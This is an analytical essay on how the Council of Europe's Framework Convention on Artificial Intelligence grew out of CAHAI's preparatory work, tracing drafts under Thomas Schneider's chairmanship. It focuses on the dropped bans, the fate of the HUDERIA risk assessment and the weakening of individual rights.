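# From CAHAI to CAI: what the Council of Europe's AI convention kept, narrowed and dropped from its preparatory work

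## What CAHAI was, what it proposed and how the work passed to Schneider

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty that commits the states that join it to keep activities involving artificial intelligence (AI) consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg with 46 member states and separate from the European Union, adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. From 2019 to 2021, the Council's Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) studied whether such a treaty was feasible and what it should contain. Another Council committee, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), then negotiated the text.

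The Council of Europe drafts treaties for states to join, but unlike the European Union it cannot legislate for its members. The Committee of Ministers, in which the member governments sit, gives a committee of state representatives a mandate to negotiate, then adopts the resulting text and opens it for signature. A state is bound only if it ratifies the treaty, which it need not do even if it voted for the text. States outside the organisation may also join many of these treaties. This system produced the European Convention on Human Rights (1950), Convention 108 on the automatic processing of personal data (1981) and the Budapest Convention on cybercrime (2001). The legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that the AI treaty makes sense only against this background, which affected how it deals with public authorities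 and private companies.

### The committee and its task

On 11 September 2019 the Committee of Ministers instructed CAHAI to consult widely and examine whether a legal framework covering AI systems from design to use was feasible, and what it might contain. The framework was to be based on the Council of Europe's existing standards. CAHAI's mandate did not include negotiations.

*CAHAI*, the Council of Europe's page on the committee, shows that membership was broad. All 47 of the organisation's member states at the time sent representatives (Russia's expulsion in 2022 reduced the number to 46). Canada, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States took part as observers. The European Union, the United Nations, the OECD, other Council of Europe bodies, technology companies, civil society organisations and universities also sent delegates.

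CAHAI divided its work among three groups. The Policy Development Group first met in September 2020 and the Consultations and Outreach Group in October. The Legal Frameworks Group, which had to work out what a treaty might contain, started only in February 2021, under Peggy Valcke of Belgium and Riccardo Villa of Italy. A nine-member bureau steered CAHAI's work. Gregor Strojin of Slovenia chaired it, with Valcke as his deputy, and the other seven members included the Swiss diplomat Thomas Schneider.

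Strojin's public statements about the task are few and rather guarded. Strojin (2021), in *AI Regulation*, a talk to a conference in Bled on 28 June 2021, summarised the committee's diagnosis as "No legal vacuum, but …", followed by a list of problems: gaps in substance and procedure, uneven levels of protection, uncertainty for those who build and use AI, and the "major limitations" of soft law (non-binding guidelines and recommendations). His subtitle was "Emerging binding legal instruments", so he evidently expected some kind of treaty. But most of his slides reproduce the committee's agreed wording, so they are better evidence of CAHAI's position than of his own. The Slovenia Times' *Risks and opportunities of AI discussed in parliament* reports that he called on another occasion for "sensible regulation entailing comprehensive solutions", which leaves the form of the regulation open.

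### Why existing law was not enough

The Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020) set out CAHAI's case for action on AI. CAHAI adopted it on 17 December, at the end of a three-day online meeting with more than 200 participants. The committee accepted that the European Convention on Human Rights and other general human rights treaties already applied to AI, because they apply whatever technology is in use. But no international treaty dealt specifically and comprehensively with AI, and the European Court of Human Rights had developed no case law on AI systems. CAHAI argued that the older treaties, written before AI was in wide use, left gaps.

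Their general wording was part of the difficulty. The right to a fair trial may well imply a right to inspect and challenge evidence that an AI system produced, but no text states this explicitly, and judges in different countries may disagree. CAHAI wanted more specific provisions to settle such questions. Lawmakers could likewise derive a duty from the right to non-discrimination, requiring developers to look for unjust bias and reduce it throughout a system's life. Discrimination law does not cover all unfair treatment. CAHAI took an example from an earlier Council of Europe study by Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, in which a system detects that people who use a certain web browser will pay more, and an online shop raises its prices for them. Those customers have no discrimination claim, because choice of browser is not a protected characteristic.

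The larger gap concerned principles that existing law did not explicitly guarantee. CAHAI named human control and oversight, technical robustness, transparency and explainability, which means being able to give people an understandable account of how a system reached its output. The nearest existing protection was Convention 108+, the modernised version of the data protection treaty, which had not yet entered into force. It gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing unless their views are considered. CAHAI objected that the treaty covers only personal data, although AI systems can harm people without processing any. CAHAI was also concerned that the word "solely" might exclude a decision from the rule if an official had glanced at it, even without the time or information to disagree with the output.

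CAHAI regarded transparency and explainability as conditions for enjoying other rights. If an authority refuses someone a benefit based on a system that nobody can explain, the applicant cannot find out whether the system discriminated and has little information with which to contest the refusal. People can go to court over breaches of their own rights, but the means of redress for collective harms, such as damage to an election or to the legal system, are poorly developed.

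The committee also did not think ethical guidelines were enough. Two consultants, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, had reviewed 116 such documents for it. They found agreement on generic principles but sharp disagreement about how to apply them. Transparency was the most common principle, but it was unclear whether it meant publishing source code, opening training data to auditors or something else. Compliance with the guidelines also depended entirely on goodwill.

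The point about general wording is the weaker part of this case. CAHAI came close to admitting this later in the study, when it said it was "not unlikely" that the Strasbourg court would read some of the new rights into existing ones. On that view, a treaty would mainly spare people the wait for a suitable case and the uncertainty in the meantime. The argument about oversight and explainability seems harder to meet by interpretation, because it calls for arrangements such as logging, documentation and audits, which a court can hardly design through its judgments.

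To fill the gaps, CAHAI proposed nine principles: respect for human dignity; prevention of harm to people's rights, democracy and the rule of law; freedom and autonomy; non-discrimination, gender equality, fairness and diversity; transparency and explainability; privacy and data protection; accountability and responsibility; democracy; and the rule of law. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) is a plain-language primer on the study for readers without legal training. David Leslie was a member of CAHAI's bureau.

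### The choice of instrument

What legal form should the principles take? CAHAI went through the possibilities and gave the advantages and drawbacks of each.

A protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights, adding new rights or adapting existing ones, would have been the strongest commitment member states could make. People would not have had to wait for the Court to recognise those rights, and the Court would have avoided the charge of stretching the Convention. But a protocol is poorly suited to detailed requirements, and it would have bound only the states that ratified it, so the Court would have had to supervise obligations that differed between states. The Court also already had too many cases and lacked technical expertise.

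Another option was to update existing treaties such as Convention 108+ or the Budapest Convention. This had a practical advantage, because national data protection authorities already existed and could have taken on AI. But each treaty covers a limited field, so states would have had to amend several, and they had finished revising Convention 108 only in 2018. CAHAI also considered combining the two options, with a protocol for the principles and an updated Convention 108+ for the duties and supervision, but it feared that this would take too long while the technology spread.

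That left a new treaty, either a convention or a framework convention. Much of the later dispute is about the difference between the two. Both are full treaties that bind the states that ratify them, and both can have a monitoring body and later protocols. A convention regulates its subject fairly concretely and typically creates rights and obligations. A framework convention sets out broader principles and a general duty on states to take certain actions, reach certain objectives or recognise certain rights, without giving those rights directly to people or companies. Individuals therefore cannot invoke those rights on the basis of ratification alone. The state must legislate first, and it has considerable discretion in how it does so.

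Suppose a welfare office cuts a woman's benefits on the advice of an AI system. A convention might give everyone the right to have a human review such a decision. Once her country had ratified it, she could rely on that right in court, at least where national law lets judges apply treaties directly (in the United Kingdom, Parliament would have to legislate first). A framework convention would instead oblige the state to adopt measures that make human review available. Her claim would then rest on a national statute, and her government would decide when to pass it, whom it covered and what exceptions it made.

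CAHAI saw merit in a convention because concrete common rules would give states and companies legal certainty, protect individuals strongly and build trust in AI products that cross borders. The Parliamentary Assembly, which brings together members of national parliaments, had recommended a binding instrument in October 2020, "possibly in the form of a convention". But CAHAI also noted that detailed obligations might be premature, that governments might refuse to sign a rigid text, and that such a text could hold back useful research if they did accept it. A framework convention would ease these worries by letting states agree on the core first and add protocols when they were ready, though each protocol would need its own ratification and the resulting set of treaties could become complicated. With either form, states could not be forced to ratify.

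The distinction between a framework convention and an ordinary convention is less sharp than the names suggest. CAHAI counted the 1997 Oviedo Convention on human rights and biomedicine as a framework convention, although its title doesn't include the word "framework". It also pointed out that drafters could avoid excessive detail in an ordinary convention.

The remaining option was soft law, in the form of a Council of Europe recommendation or national codes of conduct, quality labels and certification. Such measures are quick to introduce, easy to revise and acceptable to more governments and firms. But CAHAI considered them insufficient on their own, because they lack effective enforcement and cannot replace states' existing duties under the European Convention on Human Rights. It wanted them as a supplement, alongside practical help such as a common model for assessing the impact of AI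 systems.

It concluded that one binding instrument for AI in all sectors, "a convention or framework convention", should be combined with further binding or non-binding instruments for particular sectors. The binding text was to include fairly specific provisions on the principles and rights in the study, but without being "overly prescriptive". CAHAI did not say how negotiators should reconcile those two aims. CAI later chose a framework convention, a form that CAHAI had expressly left open. That choice did not by itself determine how weak or strong each provision would be.

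### The consultation of 2021 and the Possible Elements

Before deciding what to recommend, CAHAI consulted outside institutions, but not individuals, through a questionnaire that ran from 30 March to 9 May 2021. The secretariat and an outside expert, Marc-Antoine Dilhac, analysed the answers in the Council of Europe's *Draft analysis of the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation* (2021). Of the 260 responses, 234 came from Europe. Civil society organisations submitted 31 per cent of the responses, governments and public administrations 28 per cent, academics 20 per cent and businesses 19 per cent.

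Support for a binding instrument stood at 74 per cent. On more specific questions:

- 55 per cent wanted a ban on AI systems proven to violate human rights or to undermine democracy or the rule of law.
- 60 per cent favoured a special liability regime for AI, though 30 per cent had no opinion.
- 79 per cent thought that impact assessments belonged in a binding instrument.
- 85 per cent wanted states to set up public oversight of AI systems that may breach binding norms on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.
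- 94 per cent wanted a duty to report errors and flaws that had led, or could lead, to violations.

*AI policy, message delivered* (2021), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society group, reports that 53 per cent of respondents favoured prohibiting facial recognition in public places and 25 per cent opposed a ban. The official analysts saw no consensus on the question. They also found that, in the open answers, civil society organisations used the word "surveillance" almost two hundred times, public bodies just under twenty times and companies barely ten.

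These results need some care. The respondents chose to take part, so 74 per cent is a share of interested institutions and tells us little about European opinion at large, or about what governments would accept in a negotiation. Many respondents complained that the format was rigid, with too few options and too little room for comment. The question about bans, for instance, did not offer a moratorium. Some of ECNL's percentages are also too high. It reported that 92 per cent of respondents placed the scoring of individuals among the greatest risks, whereas the official count is 166 out of 260, or 64 per cent. (ECNL's figure is what one gets by dividing by 180, the end of the scale on the official chart.)

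The consultation did not bind the drafters. The Council of Europe's page on it, *Consultation on the elements of a legal framework on AI*, describes the report as a "non-binding support tool" for the Legal Frameworks Group. But in July 2021 the full committee told that group and the Policy Development Group to take the results into account.

Those two groups wrote CAHAI's final paper, the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022). The committee adopted it at its sixth and last plenary, which ran from 30 November to 2 December 2021. An introduction explains the general approach. The second part, by the Legal Frameworks Group, contains the elements for a treaty, in nine chapters:

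- purpose, scope and definitions
- fundamental principles
- risk classification and prohibited uses
- AI systems in general
- the public sector
- democracy
- safeguards for individuals
- civil liability
- supervision and co-operation

The Policy Development Group wrote the third part, on additional instruments. It covers a non-binding model for impact assessment, known as HUDERIA, and further rules for AI in public services.

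CAHAI was now firmer on two points than it had been a year before. The study had said that a binding instrument "could" form part of the framework. The Possible Elements recommended that the framework "should take the form of a legally binding transversal instrument", meaning one that covers all sectors. CAHAI also took a cautious position on the question that separates a convention from a framework convention. Where "feasible and necessary", it tended to favour a mixture of direct, concrete rights for individuals and obligations on states, so that the treaty would work more uniformly across countries.

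### From CAHAI to CAI

The Committee of Ministers had meanwhile prepared the next stage. CAI's terms of reference appear in Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, an online guide to the negotiations. CAI had to "establish an international negotiation process" and produce a legal framework, whereas CAHAI had been asked to examine whether one was feasible. The framework was to be "conducive to innovation", a phrase absent from CAHAI's mandate, although CAHAI had itself written that useful innovation should flourish. In very nearly the language of the feasibility study, the terms added that the framework "can be composed of" a binding transversal instrument with "general common principles", plus additional instruments for specific sectors.

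The timing may explain the resemblance. According to Digital Watch, the ministers approved the creation of CAI in 2021. The ministers' deputies did not have the Possible Elements on their agenda until 16 February 2022. CAI's terms of reference, as the guide lists them, include no instruction to follow that paper or its preference for direct rights. CAI inherited the paper as preparatory work and could depart from it.

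Member states had one vote each in CAI. Observer states, international organisations, companies and civil society groups could attend without voting. Schneider, director of international affairs at the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, chaired the committee and led the negotiations from April 2022 to September 2024. The OECD's biography, *Thomas Schneider*, lists him as chair of the Council of Europe's committee on media and information society in 2018 and 2019. From 2014 to 2017 he chaired the committee through which governments advise ICANN, the body that co-ordinates internet domain names, and there he negotiated a compromise among governments over the largest reform in ICANN's history. He had also helped to steer CAHAI's work as a member of its bureau throughout its existence, so the changes that CAI made to that work cannot be put down to his not knowing the reasoning behind it.

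The negotiations began from drafts that Schneider, as chair, had prepared with the secretariat, not from the Possible Elements themselves. The delegations then went through the text in three readings.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 April 2022 | CAI holds its first meeting, in Rome |
| 30 June 2022 | Schneider distributes the zero draft, the first treaty text |
| 6 January 2023 | Revised zero draft; negotiations begin that month, and CAI decides in February to publish the text |
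| 7 July 2023 | Consolidated working draft, with provisions provisionally agreed at the first reading and new proposals by the chair |
| 18 December 2023 | Second-reading draft, the basis for the third and final reading |
| 14 March 2024 | CAI adopts its final text |
| 17 May 2024 | The Committee of Ministers adopts the Framework Convention |
| 5 September 2024 | The Framework Convention opens for signature in Vilnius |

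The negotiators were under political pressure to finish. At their Reykjavík summit in 2023, the member states' heads of state and government promised to complete the treaty "as a priority".

Schneider (2024) expects the Framework Convention to be "one important step, but not the last" in regulating AI. In *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a talk he gave in Luxembourg two months after the signing ceremony, he compared AI with engines. Engines replaced repetitive physical labour in the nineteenth century, and AI is now replacing repetitive cognitive labour. No country has a single "engine law". Thousands of technical, legal and social norms apply to engines, the machines that contain them, the people who operate them and the infrastructure around them, and some of these norms are far more uniform across borders than others. He expects AI to need a similar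 mix. Unlike engines, AI systems and data are not physical, so people can copy, move and use them anywhere, and the systems change in nature and function over time. He therefore wants quicker and more flexible ways of making rules than those inherited from the industrial age.

CAHAI is unlikely to have objected to this, since it had recommended a general treaty with sectoral instruments around it. The comparison with engines is a good argument against putting everything into one text, but it helps less in deciding what the general text should contain. Many norms for engines, such as driving licences and emission limits, are strict and binding, and someone who accepts that AI needs many laws may still want the first to include firm prohibitions and enforceable rights.

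## Banned uses and risk assessment

In the Possible Elements, CAHAI recommended a method for sorting AI systems by the risk they pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, with classes such as "low risk", "high risk" and "unacceptable risk". It wanted the criteria to be concrete, clear and objective. It did not ask for a list of forbidden uses, but it wanted the treaty to make it possible to ban systems in the highest class.

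Every system would go through an initial review. A full impact assessment, which CAHAI called HUDERIA (human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment), would follow only if there were clear and objective signs of risk. CAHAI set this limit because a full assessment takes time and resources. The result could confirm or change the first classification, and the system would have to be assessed again if it was given a new purpose, used in a new setting or substantially changed.

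CAHAI treated a ban or moratorium as a last resort, to be used only if there was an objective finding of unacceptable risk and no other feasible measure would reduce the risk equally well. States would also need a review procedure so that they could lift a ban once the risk had fallen. CAHAI thought bans might extend to research and development. It singled out two uses of AI for "particular attention". One was the use of biometrics (measurements of the face, voice or body) to identify or categorise people or to infer their characteristics or emotions, especially where this leads to mass surveillance. The other was social scoring that determines access to essential services. CAHAI allowed for "possible legitimate exceptions" even in these cases.

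Suppose a police force plans to install cameras in a railway station and use software to infer from passengers' faces who is angry or afraid, so that officers can stop them. Under CAHAI's scheme, the initial review would almost certainly have led to a full assessment. If the full assessment had shown an unacceptable risk that no other measure could reduce as effectively, the state could have banned the system.

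### The four steps of HUDERIA

CAHAI's outline of the full assessment had four steps. For the station cameras they would run roughly as follows:

1. Risk identification: the police list what could go wrong, such as loss of privacy, more frequent stops for groups whose faces the software misreads, and people staying away from a demonstration near the station.
2. Impact assessment: they estimate how likely and how severe each effect is.
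3. Governance assessment: they establish who is responsible for preventing the harm, including the supplier, the commanding officers and any outside body, and what part the people on camera can play.
4. Mitigation and evaluation: they choose measures to reduce the harm and keep checking whether these work.

For the second step, CAHAI listed many things to examine, including the system's purpose and autonomy, the quality of its data, unintended uses, the number of people affected, the involvement of vulnerable groups, and whether the harm could be undone. CAHAI also wanted outsiders whom the system might harm to take part, with wider consultation when the impact was more severe or widespread.

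It admitted that effects on democracy and the rule of law are harder to assess than effects on human rights, for which clearly defined obligations exist. It therefore used effects on human rights as an indicator. For example, a system that hampers freedom of assembly probably hampers democracy too.

CAHAI did not design the assessment to weigh benefits against harms. It left for a later stage the question of whether a legitimate interest could justify the system despite its effects. The police therefore could not have lowered their estimate of the damage to privacy by pointing to the assaults they hoped to prevent.

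CAHAI never fully explained why the HUDERIA model was to be non-binding. It came closest when it warned that requiring assessments that diverged from the supervision and regulation already laid down in national law would be "unjustifiably costly and burdensome". It also thought that an international legal framework should not set detailed technical parameters, and a checklist covering data quality and neural networks comes close to doing so. Although the model was to be optional, CAHAI expected states to make full assessments compulsory for risky systems, and it thought that some of the criteria might have to go into the treaty.

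### Schneider's zero draft

Schneider went further on both points. His first text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), covered risk in Articles 11 to 15.

Article 11 obliged states to adopt a methodology for assessing the risk and impact of AI systems in public or private hands. The methodology "shall be based on the model set out in the Appendix", which would have made the model part of the treaty. However, the appendix contained only a title and the words "Under development". CAI's secretariat had started on the model in the Council of Europe's *Outline of HUDERIA Risk and Impact Assessment Methodology* (2022), which was dated six weeks earlier and based on CAHAI's recommendations. Schneider was therefore asking governments to comment on a duty before they could read what it involved. Once the treaty was in force, the Parties could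 have revised the appendix by unanimous decision, with the new version taking effect thirty days after its notification to the Secretary General.

Article 12 covered systems with "significant levels of risk". States would have had to make providers and users apply "all necessary preventive and mitigating measures" and keep records. Article 15 listed the aims of such measures, including preventing unlawful harm, protecting people from manipulation, and keeping access to public debate equal and fair.

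Article 13 of Schneider's text kept CAHAI's last-resort ban but slightly changed the condition for ruling it out. CAHAI would have ruled out a ban only if another measure was feasible and "equally efficient", while Article 13 ruled one out if any other measure was available to mitigate the risk. Read literally, Article 13 could have let a weak measure block a ban.

Article 14 had no counterpart in CAHAI's paper. Under the words "shall be banned" it listed:

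- the use by public authorities of AI systems "using biometrics to identify, categorise or infer emotions of individuals"
- social scoring for access to essential services, if it led to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment that was unjustified or disproportionate to people's behaviour
- any other use by public authorities that was incompatible with the core values of democratic societies, had no legitimate aim and was not necessary in such a society

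The first item is badly drafted. CAHAI had written "characteristics or emotions", and Schneider's version dropped "characteristics", so "identify" may refer to either individuals or emotions. On the first reading, the article banned all biometric identification by the state, including automatic passport gates. On the second, it did not cover ordinary facial recognition. The station cameras fall under the ban on either reading. A shop that used the same software on its customers would not have been covered, because this ban applied only to public authorities.

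It is unclear how firmly Schneider meant the list. Sweden pointed out that the draft commentary described the systems in Article 14 as "a few examples" that "may require particular attention". The second phrase comes from CAHAI and fits badly with the article's wording, "shall be banned".

### How the bans disappeared

CAI discussed the zero draft at its second meeting, from 21 to 23 September 2022, according to *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2022), a note by ICC Sweden, the Swedish branch of the International Chamber of Commerce. The list of bans was gone by January 2023. CAI published no explanation, and Stoyanova found nothing about individual states' positions in the public documents from its plenary sessions.

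The best evidence comes from a leak published by the civil liberties group Statewatch. Its *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* released the zero draft and the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The compilation includes only seven member states and one observer state, so it cannot show what most governments thought.

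Japan, an observer, named Articles 11, 13 and 14 among the provisions that seemed "too ambitious" and doubted that they were feasible. Sweden asked why Schneider had chosen these particular practices, and whether anyone had analysed the administrative burden of the risk assessments. Malta agreed that states should regulate social scoring but objected in principle to doing so in a treaty about a technology, because such a treaty would ban only the use of AI for scoring, not scoring itself. This objection is reasonable for social scoring, which can be done with paper records, but weaker for reading the emotions of everyone in a railway station, which would hardly be practicable without AI.

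Türkiye complained that the zero draft was very general even though CAHAI had already settled matters in detail through long debates. It asked CAI to restore that work, especially on risk levels and bans. The Council of Europe's commission against racism welcomed the ban on social scoring. Microsoft supported compulsory impact assessment but wanted Article 11 to state broad principles and let organisations decide how to meet them. For police use of facial recognition, it proposed strict legal safeguards, including accuracy tests across demographic groups and a published policy on use.

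Schneider's second text, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), contained neither the list nor the appendix. States would "provide effective guidance" to providers and users on assessing and reducing risks, in place of a common methodology. They would also "provide for the possibility" of a ban where the competent national authority considered it appropriate and necessary. CAHAI's conditions and review procedure were also gone. Providers and users now had to take "sufficient" measures instead of "all necessary" ones. Sweden had suggested the word "sufficient", which is some sign that the written comments influenced the text.

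Stoyanova calls the two zero drafts largely similar and dates the substantive changes to July 2023. But the outright bans disappeared from the chair's own text earlier, before negotiations on it began. The third item on the list is partly reflected in Article 5 of the revised text, which required any interference with human rights by a public authority using AI to be lawful, compatible with democratic values and necessary in pursuit of a legitimate public interest.

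The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) was a little firmer. It would have required states to "put in place mechanisms" for a ban, a moratorium or another suitable response to uses "considered incompatible" with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. An asterisk marked this as a proposal by the chair that the committee had not yet discussed. The second-reading draft, the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), had the same wording, but the whole article was in square brackets, which usually means that negotiators have not agreed on a text.

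The final text is weaker than the December 2023 wording. Article 16 of the Framework Convention provides that each Party "shall assess the need" for a ban, a moratorium or another suitable step against certain uses "where it considers such uses incompatible" with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The verb must have changed in the final reading, after December 2023. A state with no mechanism for banning such uses or otherwise acting against them would have breached the December wording, but it can comply with the final one by assessing whether such measures are needed.

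For the cameras in the station, the successive texts would have had these consequences:

| Text | What happens to the police system |
|---|---|
| Possible Elements | The state can ban it if the risk is unacceptable and nothing else would reduce the risk as well |
| Zero draft | Every Party must ban it, with no exception for policing |
| Revised zero draft | A national authority can ban it if it thinks this appropriate and necessary |
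| Consolidated working draft and second-reading draft | The state must have a mechanism for banning or otherwise restricting such systems, for use if they count as incompatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| Framework Convention | The government must assess the need for a ban only if it already considers the system incompatible with those values, and it may choose another measure |

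The police would still have other duties under the final treaty, unless the government could bring the cameras under the national security exemption. Article 4 requires measures to ensure that the use of AI is consistent with the state's human rights obligations. The rest of Article 16 requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks repeatedly throughout a system's life, with monitoring and documentation.

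These duties also changed in the last round. The December draft required states, where appropriate, to have information published about efforts to deal with risks, but the final article dropped this requirement. The duty to "integrate the perspective of all relevant stakeholders" became a duty to "consider" it, "where appropriate". However, the final text extended testing, again where appropriate, to systems that undergo significant modification.

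The convention omits CAHAI's risk classes and its initial review of every system. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the official commentary on the treaty, allows states to create risk classes, or to require those who build and use AI to assess only categories of system chosen in advance. It also allows assessments to take account of "projected benefits for society as a whole", which CAHAI had kept out of this stage. For example, police could count the assaults they expect a system to prevent.

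### Should each state decide?

The commentary is explicit that each Party determines what is "incompatible" and whether to respond with a ban, a moratorium or something else. Two states could ratify the treaty, assess the same cameras and reach opposite conclusions without either breaching this clause.

This falls well short of what many people wanted from the treaty. In *First thoughts on the revised zero draft* (2023), Global Partners Digital, a civil society group with observer status at CAI, saw the treaty's promise in "a common framework" that could strengthen human rights protection. Stoyanova concludes from the drafts that the negotiators lowered the concrete level of protection, including in the approach to risk. The clause's structure is also a problem, because the duty to consider a ban arises only once a government has decided that a use is wrong, and the government most likely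 to install emotion-reading cameras is one that sees nothing wrong with them.

In the Explanatory Report, the drafters defend leaving the decision on bans to states by saying that states are "best placed to make relevant regulatory choices", given their different legal, political, economic, social, cultural and technological circumstances. Switzerland had argued similarly in 2022, asking for as much leeway as possible in designing national mechanisms. A list of bans in a treaty is also hard to correct. Under the zero draft, every Party would have had to accept an amendment, so a clause as unclear as the one on biometrics might have stayed in place for years. States can still ban more uses themselves, since Article 22 preserves their right to give wider protection.

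The convention's explanatory report keeps CAHAI's safeguards on bans. States should consider a ban only where they find an unacceptable risk, may examine whether other measures could mitigate it, and should arrange reviews that allow them to reverse the decision. The explanatory report also adds a recommendation to consult the public. But it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, so these safeguards are closer to advice than to conditions.

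The case for flexibility is good for methods of assessment but less convincing for bans. Small and large states may well need different assessment procedures, and Stoyanova reasonably argues that a treaty without risk classes need not impose weaker duties, because it omits them as a result of being more abstract. But a short list of bans would have set a minimum and let states decide whether to go further. Putting the list in an appendix that the Parties could revise without a full amendment, as Schneider had proposed for the methodology, could have addressed the worry about outdated wording. The better explanation for the final clause may be that governments would not accept more, though the published record is too thin to prove it.

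A state bound by the European Convention on Human Rights remains bound by it, however, whatever it "considers" under Article 16 of the new treaty. A passenger whom the police stopped because of the software could still bring a claim for a breach of her existing rights, but she could not point to a rule that settles the matter in advance.

### What became of HUDERIA

HUDERIA survived even though the appendix meant to contain it was dropped. According to the Council of Europe's published edition, CAHAI's Policy Development Group had asked the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI, to turn the group's outline into a full proposal. Two organisations that had studied such assessments, ECNL and Data & Society, supported the idea but warned that the Council would have to do "a significant amount of work" to develop and test a workable method.

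Statewatch leaked the secretariat's own version for CAI, among other papers. In that confidential Council of Europe draft, the secretariat promised clear, concrete and objective criteria and a "uniform approach", while assuming that domestic authorities were better placed than an international body to make the choices. Both ideas reappear in much the same words in the commentary on Article 16. They are in tension, and the treaty largely leaves the choices to domestic authorities.

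CAI adopted the HUDERIA Methodology on 28 November 2024, almost three months after the treaty opened for signature. The Council of Europe describes it as stand-alone, non-mandatory guidance that has no legal effect and is not "intended as an interpretive aid" for the Framework Convention. CAHAI had also wanted a non-binding model, but as part of the same legal framework as the treaty. The disclaimer weakens that link. If a government's assessment of the station cameras left out half of HUDERIA's steps, a critic could not simply cite the omission as evidence that the government had breached Article 16.

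The Committee of Ministers later approved the methodology. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* page, there is now also a HUDERIA Model, called COBRA, and both are meant for public authorities and private companies. Parties may use all or part of them, adapt them, or base their own methods on them.

On 16 June 2025 the Council launched a HUDERIA Academy and an online platform to support use of the methodology, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA methodology for risk and impact assessment*. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Introduces HUDERIA for AI Risk and Impact Assessments*, a company blog post, mentions pilot projects whose results were to feed into an updated version planned for early 2026. It also describes work under way to align HUDERIA with other standards, including the OECD's framework and the risk management framework of the American standards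 institute NIST, which would address CAHAI's earlier concern about duplicate assessments. Training courses and planned pilots are weak evidence of use, and they do not show whether any authority has changed or abandoned an AI system because of a HUDERIA assessment.

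## Individual rights, remedies and supervision

A risk assessment can prevent harm, but when it fails or nobody carries one out, the people affected need to be able to find out what happened and object. In the Council of Europe's Possible Elements, CAHAI favoured combining direct rights for them with duties on states. It also said the treaty should adapt existing rights or add to them only where careful examination showed that, in their current form, they could not protect people well enough from AI.

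The Council of Europe's Framework Convention (2024) contains only duties on states, so what individuals get from it depends on the exact wording of each duty.

### From nine principles to seven

For each of its nine principles, the Council of Europe's feasibility study listed rights for individuals and obligations for states. Under freedom and autonomy, for example, people would have the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that significantly affected them. They could contest AI-informed decisions and have a person review them. They could also opt out of AI-enabled manipulation and profiling, even where no personal data were involved. States would have to require human oversight suited to the risk, and CAHAI wanted whoever intervened to be truly able to override the system.

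The treaty's seven principles are in Articles 7 to 13. They match CAHAI's list as follows:

| Feasibility study | Framework Convention |
|---|---|
| Human dignity | Article 7, together with autonomy |
| Prevention of harm | No separate principle; Articles 12 (reliability) and 16 (risk management) cover part of it |
| Freedom and autonomy | Article 7, together with dignity |
| Non-discrimination, gender equality, fairness and diversity | Article 10, equality and non-discrimination |
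| Transparency and explainability | Article 8, transparency and oversight |
| Privacy and data protection | Article 11 |
| Accountability and responsibility | Article 9 |
| Democracy; the rule of law | Article 5, a general obligation outside the list of principles |
| No equivalent | Article 13, safe innovation |

The main loss from the shorter list is the rights that CAHAI had attached to the missing principles, since most of the principles themselves reappear elsewhere. Under dignity, CAHAI had listed a right to refuse to deal with an AI system that could harm a person's dignity, and a duty on states to reserve some tasks for humans. Article 7 only obliges each Party to "adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy" in relation to AI.

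Article 10 likewise ties the ban on discrimination to existing international and national law. CAHAI's example of a gap was online shoppers who pay more because of their web browser, and they are still unprotected unless their own country's law covers them. Its second paragraph, on overcoming inequalities, is more ambitious, but it only requires states to act in line with their existing human rights obligations.

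Explainability appears only in the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), which makes it "subject to technical feasibility". CAHAI had also accepted that some outputs cannot be explained, but it wanted independent auditors to be able to examine the system in those cases. The treaty goes further than CAHAI on AI-generated content. Article 8 requires measures on identifying such content, whereas CAHAI had left deepfakes to later, more specialised instruments. The idea first appeared, in square brackets, in the second-reading draft.

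### The safeguards and a refused benefit

Suppose a woman applies for housing benefit. A program scores her application, and an official reads the score and refuses her. CAHAI did not want the general treaty to regulate social benefits as such, which it left to sectoral instruments, but its general rules on public administration would have covered her case. The successive texts would have given her the following:

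| Text | Notice that AI informed the refusal | Review by a human | Choice of a human contact | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible Elements | Right | Right, unless overriding legitimate grounds exclude it | Right | Right to challenge the refusal before a national authority |
| Zero draft | Yes, if AI substantially informed the refusal | Right, on the same condition | Where appropriate | Redress for unlawful harm |
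| Revised zero draft | Where appropriate | Right, if the refusal affects human rights | Where appropriate | Redress for unlawful harm to human rights |
| Consolidated working draft | Where appropriate | Only if other law provides it | Where appropriate | Effective remedy for a human rights violation |
| Second-reading draft | Where appropriate | Only if other law provides it | None | Effective remedy, with its scope and a complaints route still in brackets |
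| Framework Convention | Where appropriate, if the system could significantly affect human rights | Only if other law provides it | None | Remedy where existing obligations require one, and a way to complain |

Even the Council of Europe's zero draft did not grant rights outright. It required states to "ensure" that a right to human review existed, and national law governed how people exercised it. But the draft defined the right, so a government could not have complied by offering something else.

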